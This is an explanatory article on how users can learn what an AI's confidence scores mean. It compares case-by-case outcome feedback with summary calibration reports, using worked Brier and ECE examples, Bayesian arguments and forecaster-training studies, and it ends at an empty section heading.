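# Case-by-case and summary feedback for learning what an AI's confidence means

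## Confidence scores, calibration and two ways to report outcomes

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, a number such as 80% that is meant to be the probability that the answer is right. The score is intended to help a person choose between the AI's judgement and their own on each answer, but it does so only if they know how often answers with that score are right. Of the answers scored 80%, one system may get eight in ten right and another six in ten, even though both display the same score.

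More accurate systems do not always have more trustworthy scores. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that as neural networks became more accurate, their scores moved further from the true hit rate. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites later work that found some recent models to be among the best calibrated. The gap between score and hit rate varies between systems, so a user who changes systems has to learn it again from outcomes.

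Those outcomes can reach the user in two ways. With case-by-case feedback, the user learns after each decision whether the answer was right. With summary feedback, the user gets a periodic report of how often the AI was right at each confidence level.

### One record, reported twice

Suppose one person has put 20 questions to one AI, and every answer came with a score of 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%. Case by case, the record runs like this:

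Case-by-case feedback on 20 answers from an AI, with its confidence in each answer followed by the outcome, could look like this: 80% right, 60% wrong, 90% right, 70% right, 80% wrong, 90% right, 60% right, 70% wrong, 90% wrong, 80% right, 60% wrong, 70% right, 90% right, 80% wrong, 60% wrong, 70% right, 80% right, 60% right, 90% right, 70% wrong.

Twelve answers were right and eight were wrong. Learning more than that requires keeping records. The fifth answer, an 80% that turned out wrong, does not prove a fault, because one in five such answers should be wrong. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, makes the same point about human judges. One false statement to which a judge gave a probability of 0.7 does not invalidate the judgement, but something is wrong if only 25 of 10,000 such statements are true.

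The summary of the same 20 answers is short:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |

An AI is calibrated when the first column matches the last. For this AI, the two differ at every confidence level. It is overconfident, meaning that it is right less often than its confidence scores imply. Its scores average 75%, but 60% of its answers were right. An underconfident AI is right more often than its scores imply, for instance when 95% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

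A plot of the last column against the first is a calibration curve. Points fall on the diagonal when calibration is perfect, below it when the AI is overconfident and above it when the AI is underconfident. If scores can take any value, researchers first group them into ranges, such as 0.60 to 0.69, and then plot the share right in each range against the average score.

The table also shows discrimination (or resolution), which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration doesn't measure this. The share right climbs from 40% at the lowest scores to 80% at the highest, so a higher score does mean an answer is more likely to be right. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, illustrate the difference with a doctor who gives every newborn a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor is almost perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.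 Another doctor who is far too sure of every guess, but right more often than chance, would have poor calibration and some discrimination.

### Putting numbers on the record

The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, measures both properties at once. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average squared gap:

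$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. (An older convention doubles the score, so the scale runs to 2 instead of 1.) The 20 answers score 0.245, hardly better than the 0.25 they would score if each had a confidence of 50%.

One number cannot show where the trouble lies, so the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the version for someone who picks an answer and then states a probability that it is right, which is also what an AI with a confidence score does:

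$$B = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} n_t (c_t - a_t)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} n_t (a_t - a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{outcome variability}}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of answers at confidence level $t$, $c_t$ is the stated confidence at that level, $a_t$ is the share of those answers that are right, and $a$ is the share of all answers that are right. For the 20 answers, the three terms are 0.025, 0.020 and 0.240, and 0.025 − 0.020 + 0.240 = 0.245, as before. In rain forecasting, the third term depends on how often it rains, which the forecaster can't control. When an AI rates its own answers, the term depends on how often the AI is right, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling it "knowledge".

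A second AI is also right 60% of the time but attaches 60% confidence to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, its discrimination is zero, and its Brier score is 0.240, slightly better than the first AI's. Yet its scores are useless for deciding which answers to accept, and feedback about them can't help, because every answer has the same score. A user who has the table can correct the first AI's calibration by reading 90% as 80% and 60% as 40%.

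Machine-learning researchers more often report expected calibration error (ECE), which covers calibration alone. They sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, usually 15 bins of equal width according to *Beyond ECE* (2026), and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share right in bin $m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is the average confidence there. An equivalent form is easier by hand. At 60%, five answers should have produced three right ones and produced two, a shortfall of 1. The other levels fall short by 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The total is 3, and 3 divided by 20 answers is an ECE of 0.15.

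ECE depends on the number of bins. In an example from *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025), the same nine answers have an ECE of about 0.104 with five bins and about 0.176 with ten. ECE also ignores discrimination, so a model that labels every picture "cat" with 70% confidence has an ECE of 0 if 70% of the pictures are cats. The worst defect for a user may be that the formula takes absolute values, which removes the direction of the error, so an ECE of 0.15 doesn't show whether to mark the scores down or up. Some measures keep the direction, such as one Lane lists, the ratio of the sum of the scores to the number of right answers. Here it is 15 to 12, or 1.25, and anything above 1 means overconfidence. But this ratio is a single figure for the whole record, so errors at different confidence levels can cancel out. Of these reports, a user can apply only the table or the curve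 to the next answer.

### When following the AI pays

Reliance means following the AI's answer instead of one's own. If wrongly following the AI is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, relying on it is the better choice exactly when it is more likely than the user to be right on the question at hand. The user therefore has to compare their own accuracy with the AI's true accuracy at the stated confidence level, and the confidence score is only an estimate of the AI's accuracy.

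Suppose a user working alone gets 75% of questions right, whatever the AI's score, and that the shares in the table are the AI's lasting rates, though five answers per level are far too few to establish that. Over 20 questions, the user working alone expects 15 right answers. A user who takes the scores at face value follows the AI at 80% and 90% and expects 14.5, fewer than by ignoring it. A user who knows the table follows the AI only at 90% and expects 15.25. This small gain comes entirely from knowing how often the AI is right at each score. With an underconfident AI, a user who believes the scores rejects AI answers they should have accepted.

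Miscalibration changes the confidence score at which a user should start accepting an AI's answers. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), people judged from the score alone whether an AI was right. The best cut-off was 50% when the researchers did not shift the scores, 75% when they made the AI overconfident and 25% when they made it underconfident. Participants could learn such a constant bias from feedback.

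Without feedback, people seem to rely on whatever confidence they see. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The "AI" was a script that answered 10 of the 20 puzzles correctly, while unaided people in a pilot got about 26% right. The study called the label calibrated on eight puzzles, where a right answer was marked high or a wrong one low, and miscalibrated on seven, where a right answer was marked low or a wrong one high. The remaining five puzzles had a medium label.

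The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles but by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones, with a confidence interval that reached zero. On the miscalibrated puzzles, people gave up right answers for wrong advice labeled high confidence, and they rejected right advice labeled low confidence. The study measured the second error with an odds ratio that compares rejecting correct advice with accepting it. The ratio was 0.54 on the calibrated puzzles and 6.29 on the miscalibrated ones.

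Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in an unusual way, however. Calibration is a property of a large set of answers, and a perfectly calibrated AI is still wrong on one in ten of its 90% answers. The study would count each of those as miscalibrated. If people give the confidence label any weight, sorting the puzzles by whether the label pointed the right way makes a gap between the two groups almost inevitable. All participants also used the same mixed AI, so the study did not compare people who used a calibrated system with people who used a miscalibrated one. The two groups also contained different puzzles in a fixed order, which the researchers list as a possible confound. The safer reading is that people rely heavily on the label and do worse wherever it is wrong.

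Participants were never shown the right answers, but they rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that they half-noticed the mismatches. That may be so, but a gap this small could also come from people who checked a confident wrong answer and saw that it did not work.

### Feedback about whose confidence, and of what kind

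Most research on feedback and calibration comes from training human forecasters, who get feedback on probabilities they stated themselves. A forecaster who learns that their 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time can start saying 75%. An AI's user cannot change the AI's scores, only how they interpret them and when they act on them, and they must do this without access to the process that produced the scores. The user also has to know how often their own judgments are correct, because whether to rely on the AI depends on how its accuracy compares with theirs. Findings about forecasters are relevant to AI users but may not fully apply to them.

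The forecasting literature does supply the vocabulary. Stone and Opel, who build on a distinction by Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, separate three types of feedback:

- Outcome feedback is information on whether a particular judgement was correct. Case-by-case feedback about an AI is outcome feedback.
- Performance feedback is information about the accuracy of someone's judgements in general, for instance that they were overconfident. Benson and Önkal divided it further, and the kind they call calibration feedback corresponds to the summary table above, with the AI in the forecaster's place.
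- Environmental feedback is information about the thing to be judged. Stone and Opel's example is telling a doctor that high fever goes with pneumonia. For an AI's user the nearest equivalent would be a note that the AI does badly on blurred images or on questions about recent events.

*Feedback-labelling synergies in judgmental stock price forecasting* (Goodwin, Önkal-Atay and colleagues, 2003) describes the practical trade-off between outcome and performance feedback. Outcomes are immediate and easy to understand, but each one is noisy and draws attention to the latest case. Performance feedback filters out the noise by averaging over cases, but it needs a fair number of judgements to be informative and lags when conditions change.

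Experiments rarely give people a summary while hiding the outcomes. Goodwin and colleagues gave every group the outcomes, because a stock forecaster would rarely lack the latest price. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Onkal and Muradoglu, 1995), the performance-feedback group received everything the outcome groups did, along with calibration scores and an overall accuracy score. Both studies therefore compare outcomes alone with outcomes plus a summary.

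## What each kind of feedback can teach in principle

### Why the counts are enough

Bernardo and Smith (2000), in *Bayesian Theory*, introduce exchangeability with the example of someone who repeatedly tosses a drawing pin in the same way and notes whether it lands point up. Most people would regard the order of the results as irrelevant. Results are exchangeable for an observer who gives every reordering of them the same probability. Treating an AI's 80% answers as exchangeable means judging that nothing known beforehand makes one of them more likely to be right than another, and that the AI is neither improving nor getting worse.

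The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards an unending series of yes-or-no results as exchangeable must reason as if each result were an independent draw at some fixed but unknown rate. For the 80% answers, that rate is the share that would turn out right in the long run. Call it $\theta$. If $k$ of $n$ answers were right, the probability of the exact sequence is

$$P(\text{sequence}\mid\theta) = \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}$$

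and the order appears nowhere in it. In the record of 20 answers above, the five scored 80% came out right, wrong, right, wrong, right. That sequence has probability $\theta^3(1-\theta)^2$, and so do the nine other sequences with three right answers out of five. The value is 0.035 if the true rate is 60% and 0.020 if it is 80%, so the evidence favours 60% by about 1.7 to 1. A user who watched the results come in has this much evidence, and so does a user who only read "3 of 5". Statisticians call a summary of this kind a sufficient statistic, because it keeps all the information that the data hold about the unknown rate.

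A whole record is not exchangeable, since anyone would expect the 90% answers to do better than the 60% ones. Bernardo and Smith deal with this through a variation on the pin, in which one pin serves for the odd tosses and another for the even ones. An observer can still judge the results exchangeable within each group. De Finetti himself spoke of trials of different types, as *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) recounts, with exchangeability holding among trials of the same type. If the confidence level is the type, the probability of the whole record is

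$$\prod_{t}\theta_t^{\,k_t}(1-\theta_t)^{\,n_t-k_t}$$

with one unknown rate $\theta_t$ for each level. For the 20 answers, eight numbers determine it: how many answers there were at each of four levels, and how many of them were right. Diaconis (2022), in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*, gives a version of the theorem that leads to the same place. If each answer is a pair (its score, and whether it was right) and the pairs are exchangeable, the probability of any sequence of them depends only on the two-way table of counts.

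An ideal learner, who forgets nothing and updates correctly, ends up with the same beliefs about calibration from either kind of feedback. If real people learn more from one than the other, the cause has to be memory, attention, timing or the rule by which they learn. To build the summary mentally for an AI with five confidence levels, a user has to keep track of ten running numbers. Someone who gets a report after every 50 answers has no new feedback during the first 49, while someone who sees each outcome can start adjusting immediately. As long as exchangeability holds, this earlier start is the only advantage of case-by-case feedback for an ideal learner.

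The summary has to include counts as well as percentages, because the same percentage can leave different amounts of uncertainty. Both 3 right answers out of 5 and 300 out of 500 give a hit rate of 60%. Suppose a user starts out thinking every hit rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After 3 out of 5, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 22% and 88%. After 300 out of 500, the range is about 56% to 64%.

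### Which answers failed, and when

The argument fails when the user can tell the answers apart. Say an AI has given 200 answers at 80% confidence, and 140 of them were right. It got 85 of 100 right on general knowledge and 55 of 100 on recent events. A summary by confidence level shows 70% accuracy. A user who is right 75% of the time alone on both topics would therefore ignore the AI and expect 150 right answers over the next 200 such questions. A user who noticed that the AI's accuracy differed by topic would follow it on general knowledge, rely on themselves for recent events and expect 160.

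Case-by-case feedback can teach a user that an AI's confidence means different things for different kinds of question, because the user sees each outcome next to its question. If the AI is right 85% of the time on one kind and 55% on another, about 36 answers of each kind give a standard statistical test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But that assumes the user already suspects that recent events are different. A user who tests twenty possible distinctions, each with a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, should expect to find one pattern that isn't there.

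The same 140 out of 200 could also come from an AI that got 90 of its first 100 answers right, then 50 of the next 100 after its developer updated it. The count is correct, but the AI's accuracy was not 70% either before or after the update. Someone who saw the outcomes in order could have noticed the drop.

A summary can recover some of this information if its compiler splits the results by topic or month, but they have to know which splits matter. Each split also leaves fewer cases in each group, and there are already few cases.

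### How many outcomes it takes

An AI might attach 80% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, and a user might want to know whether its true accuracy is 70% or 80%. Each right answer shifts the odds towards 80% by a factor of 8/7, and each wrong answer shifts them towards 70% by a factor of 3/2. If the user starts with even odds, a typical ten answers, seven right and three wrong, leave the odds at about 1.3 to 1 in favour of 70%, which is very weak evidence. A hundred answers, 70 of them right, leave them at about 17 to 1.

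For a conventional test, the number of cases needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{c(1-c)} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{c-p}\right)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $p$ is the true share right. The constant 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, so that the test wrongly flags a calibrated AI 5% of the time, in one direction or the other. The constant 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of catching a miscalibrated one. With $c = 0.8$ and $p = 0.7$, the bracket comes to about 11.7 and its square to 137.

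| True share right among answers scored 80% | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 36 |
| 70% | 137 |
| 75% | 528 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed, because that number varies with the inverse square of the gap. These figures also assume every reported outcome is true and arrives promptly. False or late reports increase the number of cases needed.

Those 137 cases cover only one level. If an AI uses five levels equally often, the user needs about 685 cases to get 137 for each, which takes about 14 working weeks at ten questions a day. Few AIs will spread their scores so evenly. If only one answer in twenty comes with a score of 60%, the user needs about 2,740 answers to get 137 at that level.

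A user often needs less certainty than a significance test requires. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone should follow answers the AI gives with 80% confidence whether those answers are right 80% or 70% of the time, so telling the two rates apart doesn't help them. The difference does matter to someone who is right 75% of the time alone, but choosing wrongly would give them only five fewer right answers in a hundred. The data matter most when the AI's true rate is far from what the score suggests and on the other side of the user's own accuracy, and such gaps are also the quickest to detect.

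### Assuming a smooth curve

The figure of 685 comes from treating each confidence level as a separate problem, so that the user learns nothing about answers at 70% from 137 answers at 80%. Hardly anyone would reason like that, because an AI that is overconfident at 80% is probably overconfident at 70% too.

De Finetti's framework allows this. Diaconis explains that for two groups of yes-or-no results, each exchangeable within itself, the observer's beliefs amount to one prior distribution over pairs of rates. The two rates need not be independent. If a learner believes they are probably close together, evidence about one is also evidence about the other. Some link of this kind is unavoidable when scores can take any value, because an AI that answers with 83.4% confidence may never have given that exact score before. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*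 notes that when the types (here, scores) form a continuous set, prediction typically concerns a new type and all the information about it is indirect.

Linking the confidence levels saves more data when the learner assumes more about how they are related. Take an AI that uses the levels 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often and is ten points overconfident at all of them. A learner who assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same at every level has one unknown instead of five, and needs about 156 cases in total to detect the gap. A learner who allows the gap to change linearly with confidence has two unknowns, and needs roughly 200 cases in total to detect a ten-point gap at 80%. Detecting one at 50% or 90% takes roughly 400, because those levels have neighbours on only one side.

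The saving disappears if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the AI is perfectly calibrated up to 80%, but its 90% answers are right only 70% of the time. The average gap is four points, so a learner who assumes a constant gap will eventually lower every score by four points, reading 90% as 86% and 60% as 56%. Both readings are wrong, and more data will only make the learner more confident in them.

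Neither format has an advantage in principle. Someone who reads the counts can fit the same curve as someone who saw the outcomes, because the counts contain the same evidence about the curve.

### Learning by a fixed fraction

People who learn from one outcome at a time rarely keep a tally. The delta rule is a simple model of what they might do instead. It keeps a running estimate $v$ of how often answers at a given confidence level are right, and after each outcome it moves the estimate by a fixed fraction $a$ of the error:

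$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a\,(g_t - v_t)$$

where $g_t$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. (Psychologists also call it the Rescorla–Wagner rule; Li and Steyvers fitted a version with two parameters, covering all confidence levels at once, to people learning about an AI.) With $a = 0.2$ and an estimate of 70%, a right answer raises the estimate to 76% and a wrong one lowers it to 56%.

Applied repeatedly, the rule gives the latest outcome a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. The last ten outcomes carry 89% of the weight, however long the record is. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) note in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* that giving each new episode a constant weight always produces recency, meaning that recent outcomes count for more than earlier ones.

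The rule is right on average. If the AI is right with a constant probability $p$, the estimate settles around $p$, but it never stops moving. To find how widely it swings, rewrite the rule as $v_{t+1} = (1-a)v_t + a g_t$. The new outcome is independent of the old estimate, so the two variances add, and the variance of a single outcome is $p(1-p)$. Once the learner has seen many outcomes, the variance $V$ of the estimate is the same before and after each update:

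$$V = (1-a)^2 V + a^2 p(1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = p(1-p)\,\frac{a}{2-a}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $p = 0.7$, $V$ is 0.023 and the standard deviation is about 0.15. A tally of 200 cases has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.21/200}$, or about 0.03. A tally of $n$ cases has the same variance as the delta rule when $n = (2-a)/a$, which is 9 for $a = 0.2$. This learner's estimate of the AI's hit rate therefore never becomes more precise than a tally of nine cases, however many outcomes they see.

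The earlier user, who is right 75% of the time alone, should ignore AI answers that are right only 70% of the time. Their delta-rule estimate will be above 75% nearly 40% of the time, and they will then follow the AI by mistake. With a 200-case tally, they would do so about 6% of the time. Each mistake lowers the chance of a right answer by five points, so the delta rule loses about two right answers per hundred questions and the tally about 0.3. The loss is modest because the AI and the user are nearly equally accurate. If the AI's true rate were far below 75%, mistakes would be rarer but each would lower the chance of a right answer by more.

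A fixed learning rate does have the advantage of giving old outcomes less and less weight. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time for 100 answers and then, after an update, only 50% of the time. After ten more answers, the delta-rule estimate has fallen to 54% on average, while a tally of the whole record is still at 86%. The tally needs about 700 answers from the updated AI to come within five points of the true rate. Wulff and colleagues mention a changing environment as one reason people might discount old episodes. A user who expects the AI to change is right to discount them too, though perhaps not as steeply as 20% per outcome.

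The tally is a delta rule whose fraction shrinks. With $a = 1/n$ for the $n$th outcome, the formula gives the ordinary running average. The choice between a tally and a fixed fraction therefore determines how much weight new outcomes get as evidence accumulates. A fixed fraction of about 0.01 matches the precision of a 200-case tally, but if the true rate changes, the learner takes 69 outcomes to move halfway to the new one. A summary of only the last 50 cases is a compromise, with a standard deviation of about 0.065 and no information from older cases.

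### Rare errors, counted and described

Small samples cause the most trouble at high confidence, where errors are rare. The probability of getting ten cases in a row right is 0.60 for an AI that is right 95% of the time and 0.20 for one that is right 85% of the time. A run of ten correct cases is only about three times as likely with the better AI. It takes 19 cases to bring the probability of an error-free run at 85% accuracy below 5%.

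Small samples are also more likely to understate how often a rare event happens than to overstate it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source in which some event has a probability of 10%. The expected count is two, which 285 of them see, while 323 see the event more often and 392 see it once or never. The same figures apply to 1,000 users who each check 20 answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, so more of them would overestimate the AI than underestimate it. Their estimates would still be right on average, because the people who see too many errors are further off than the people who see too few.

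The experiment in that paper tested whether people choose differently when they learn probabilities by sampling instead of reading them. A hundred students at the Technion chose between pairs of gambles for real money. Half of them read the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked for free to see what it paid, before making one choice that counted. One problem offered an 80% chance of 4 points or 3 points for certain. The gamble is worth more on average, and 88% of the samplers took it, compared with 36% of the readers. Another problem offered a 10% chance of 32 points or 3 points for certain, and there only 20% of the samplers took the gamble, compared with 48% of the readers. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The readers chose as if they gave the rare outcome more weight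 than its probability warranted, and the samplers chose as if they gave it less.

Much of this came from how few draws the samplers made, a median of 15 per problem across both buttons. In the problem with the 32-point prize, 18 of the 25 never saw the prize. Over all problems, 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied, and their choices followed what they had seen. When the rare outcome was bad, they chose the option containing it 92% of the time if they had seen it less often than expected, and 50% of the time otherwise. Recency also played a part, as the average payoffs in the later half of each person's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half.

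Critics questioned whether the difference was psychological. According to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that it came from sampling error. The samplers had seen fewer rare events, so they were in effect facing a different problem. If sampling error explained the whole difference, people would learn equally well from experience and description, and the samplers would only have needed more draws.

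Wulff and colleagues tested this on a much larger dataset of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found a smaller gap than in the first experiment, 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points depending on the measure. Sampling error was its largest cause. The median sampler drew 20 times, and in 36% of trials samplers missed at least one possible outcome. Samplers usually chose the option with the better average in their own sample (a median of 66% of choices, and 89% when the sample had missed an outcome), while readers picked the option with the higher expected value 55% of the time.

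But the gap remained in trials with little or no sampling error. Wulff and colleagues selected 3,681 trials in which the frequency a person had experienced was within a tenth of the true probability, and the samplers still chose as if rare outcomes counted for less. The evidence for individual problems is thinner. Only six problems, with 690 trials between them, had enough matching trials to examine separately, and five showed the gap. Earlier experiments that tried to reduce or remove sampling error by other means, such as making people draw 100 times, found gaps from 3.5 to 26.1 points. Some of these methods had side effects, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

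Recency appeared when people decided for themselves when to stop sampling, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Wulff and colleagues point out that a plain delta rule would predict recency in both cases, so the rule cannot fully explain how people combine a series of outcomes. The limited evidence the review cites also suggests that people have a reasonable sense of how often they saw each outcome, at least when researchers pool their answers.

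If these experimental results carry over to AI, people who only see outcomes would rely too much on an AI that is right 95% of the time, because they would give its rare errors too little weight. People who read "right 95% of the time" would give those errors too much weight and rely on the AI too little. There are reasons to expect a weaker effect. The readers in these experiments got exact probabilities, whereas a summary of an AI's record is an estimate from a finite sample. *The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) also notes that such tasks give people summary statistics and exclude feedback and learning, whereas an AI's user who gets a summary will usually go on seeing outcomes too.

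The samplers also differed from an AI's user in that they could look at outcomes without consequences before choosing. A closer match is the design that Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call full feedback, in which every choice pays out and the person also sees what the other option would have paid. A user who learns after each decision whether the AI was right, whether or not they followed it, is in much the same position. Repeated choice with feedback does not seem to remove the effect. In an earlier experiment that Hertwig and colleagues describe, people chose repeatedly between the 80% gamble and the certain 3, seeing only the payoff of the option they had picked. They took the gamble 63% of the time, compared with 20% in a study that described the options.

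The options the user is choosing between may matter more. In the meta-analysis, the gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, but when both were risky it nearly disappeared on one measure and shrank substantially on the other. A user deciding between the AI's answer and their own faces two risky options, since either answer may be wrong, so the smaller gap seems the better guide. The larger gap is more likely to apply when the alternative is to check the answer by a slow but reliable method, because checking is close to a certain option that takes a known amount of time and effort. A long run of correct answers could then lead people to stop checking, even when errors are frequent enough to make checking worthwhile.

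## Training forecasters to be calibrated

An ideal learner would learn about as much from case-by-case outcomes as from summary counts, so finding any real difference between them takes experiments on people. The oldest of these experiments studied people's confidence in their own answers. A typical participant picks one of two answers to a general-knowledge question, such as which of two cities has more people, and gives a probability between 50% and 100% that the choice is right. After a few hundred questions, a researcher can draw that person's calibration curve the same way as for an AI.

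Most untrained people are overconfident, and their confidence changes too little with the difficulty of the questions. Stone and Opel give rough boundaries for this "hard–easy effect". People are overconfident on questions they get right 50–70% of the time, underconfident on those they get right 80% of the time or more, and best calibrated in between. The effect can mislead training studies, because a group that gets easier questions after training will look less overconfident even if it has learned nothing about its own confidence.

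### A report after every 200 answers

The best-known training study is Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980). Their first group completed 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After every session, each trainee got a personal report with a calibration curve, a Brier score and measures of calibration and overconfidence, and spent five to ten minutes going over it with the experimenter. Calibration improved considerably, and nearly all of the gain came after the first report. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern.

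*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, a follow-up by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), reports that trainees never learned the right answer to any question. The study is therefore one of the few tests of summary feedback without outcomes. The full training took 11 sessions and 2,200 answers, and the summaries alone were enough to calibrate trainees' confidence. Unsurprisingly, one report produced most of the improvement. Two hundred answers are enough to estimate a person's average overconfidence to within about three percentage points, and the correction is easy to state ("your 90% answers are right 75% of the time").

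The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training, so the average gain includes people who had almost nothing to learn.

The follow-up tested how well the training lasted. Sixteen of the 24 trainees came back, six of them a year after 11 sessions and ten of them three to six months after three sessions. They answered 500 questions about populations, distances and dates, as did a group of untrained people recruited through a state employment office and eight experts. The experts were researchers and assistants who had studied calibration, the two authors among them. After dropping two people who had misread the instructions, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had these results:

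| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Experts (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus share right, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration term of the Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Rise in confidence per 10-point rise in accuracy, in points | 3.7 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

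The trained group had the best calibration score, months after its last report. But Lichtenstein and Fischhoff doubted their own result. From the scores on the harder and easier halves of the test, they estimated that trained people would be neither over- nor underconfident on a test where they got 63% right. The trained group got about 68% right on this test and 67% in its last training round, so its good score may only reflect a follow-up about as hard as the training. The last row of the table supports this doubt. When questions got easier, the trained people raised their confidence no more than untrained people did. They had learned to be less sure in general, but not when to be sure. The researchers also didn't assign people to the three groups at random.

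The experts had no report on their own answers, but they knew from the literature that people tend to be overconfident. All eight were underconfident, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that they had overcorrected in trying to avoid the familiar error. They adjusted their confidence to difficulty better than the other groups, though still far from fully. A summary of people's general errors showed them which way to correct but not by how much.

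### Outcomes alone against a summary

Unlike the work above, Benson and Önkal's study directly compared summary feedback with outcome feedback. Participants forecast 55 football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before the second, third and fourth. One group got only the outcomes. The others got performance feedback on calibration, on resolution (discrimination), or on the components of a "covariance" decomposition, which is another way of splitting up the Brier score.

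Outcome feedback alone had very little effect. Calibration feedback improved the forecasters' calibration and reduced their tendency to give events too high a probability. Resolution and covariance feedback did little more than outcome feedback. Stone and Opel also found that calibration feedback did not change discrimination, and that people who got feedback on their discrimination did not improve on any measure, including discrimination itself. This difference makes sense because a forecaster who hears "your 80% forecasts come true 65% of the time" knows to lower those forecasts, while one who hears "your forecasts separate winners from losers poorly" learns nothing about football that would help separate them.

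As in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study, the gain came in a single step, but later, between the second and third sessions. The first report covered only 55 forecasts, five or six for each of ten probability levels, and a curve drawn from so few would be hard to learn from. The first report in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's study covered 200 answers. This difference may explain the delay, although people may also have needed a second report before they understood what the reports meant.

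Performance feedback also led people to switch from two-digit probabilities such as 0.73 to one-digit ones such as 0.7, and those who got calibration or resolution feedback used fewer different values. Either change puts more forecasts at each probability level, which makes a calibration report easier to read. The forecasters may therefore have been adapting to the report's format as well as to their errors.

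Outcome feedback without a summary did have an effect in three other experiments that Stone and Opel review. Arkes and colleagues (1987) gave participants five practice questions that looked easy but were hard, and told half the participants the answers. On the next 30 questions, those who had not heard the answers were overconfident, while those who had were, if anything, slightly underconfident. Stankov and Crawford (1997) found that outcome feedback increased overconfidence on a vocabulary test. Petrusic and Baranski (1997) found that it improved calibration on a difficult task but not on an easy one.

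Stone and Opel propose that outcome feedback changes overconfidence only to the extent that it gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing, so in effect it works as performance feedback. Someone who misses most of five "easy" questions can tell they were overconfident without a tally, but someone whose 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time would see nothing wrong in the individual hits and misses. The explanation fits all three experiments, although Stone and Opel reached it after seeing the results, and it would be hard to refute without an independent measure of how well participants thought they were doing.

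*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reviews the later work and finds it similarly mixed. It lists four studies in which outcome feedback improved calibration and at least one in which it did not. Outcome feedback can also do harm through hindsight bias, in which people who have just learned an answer believe they knew it all along. More studies support performance feedback, but there are exceptions. The result least favourable to summaries is from Du and colleagues (2012), who found that outcomes plus performance feedback were no better than outcomes alone. Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) found that performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration, the reverse of the usual pattern. Stone and Opel attribute this to the study's method. Sharp and colleagues let participants skip questions and dropped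 more than a third of the questions as a result, which left few judgements per person.

### What a calibration graph changes

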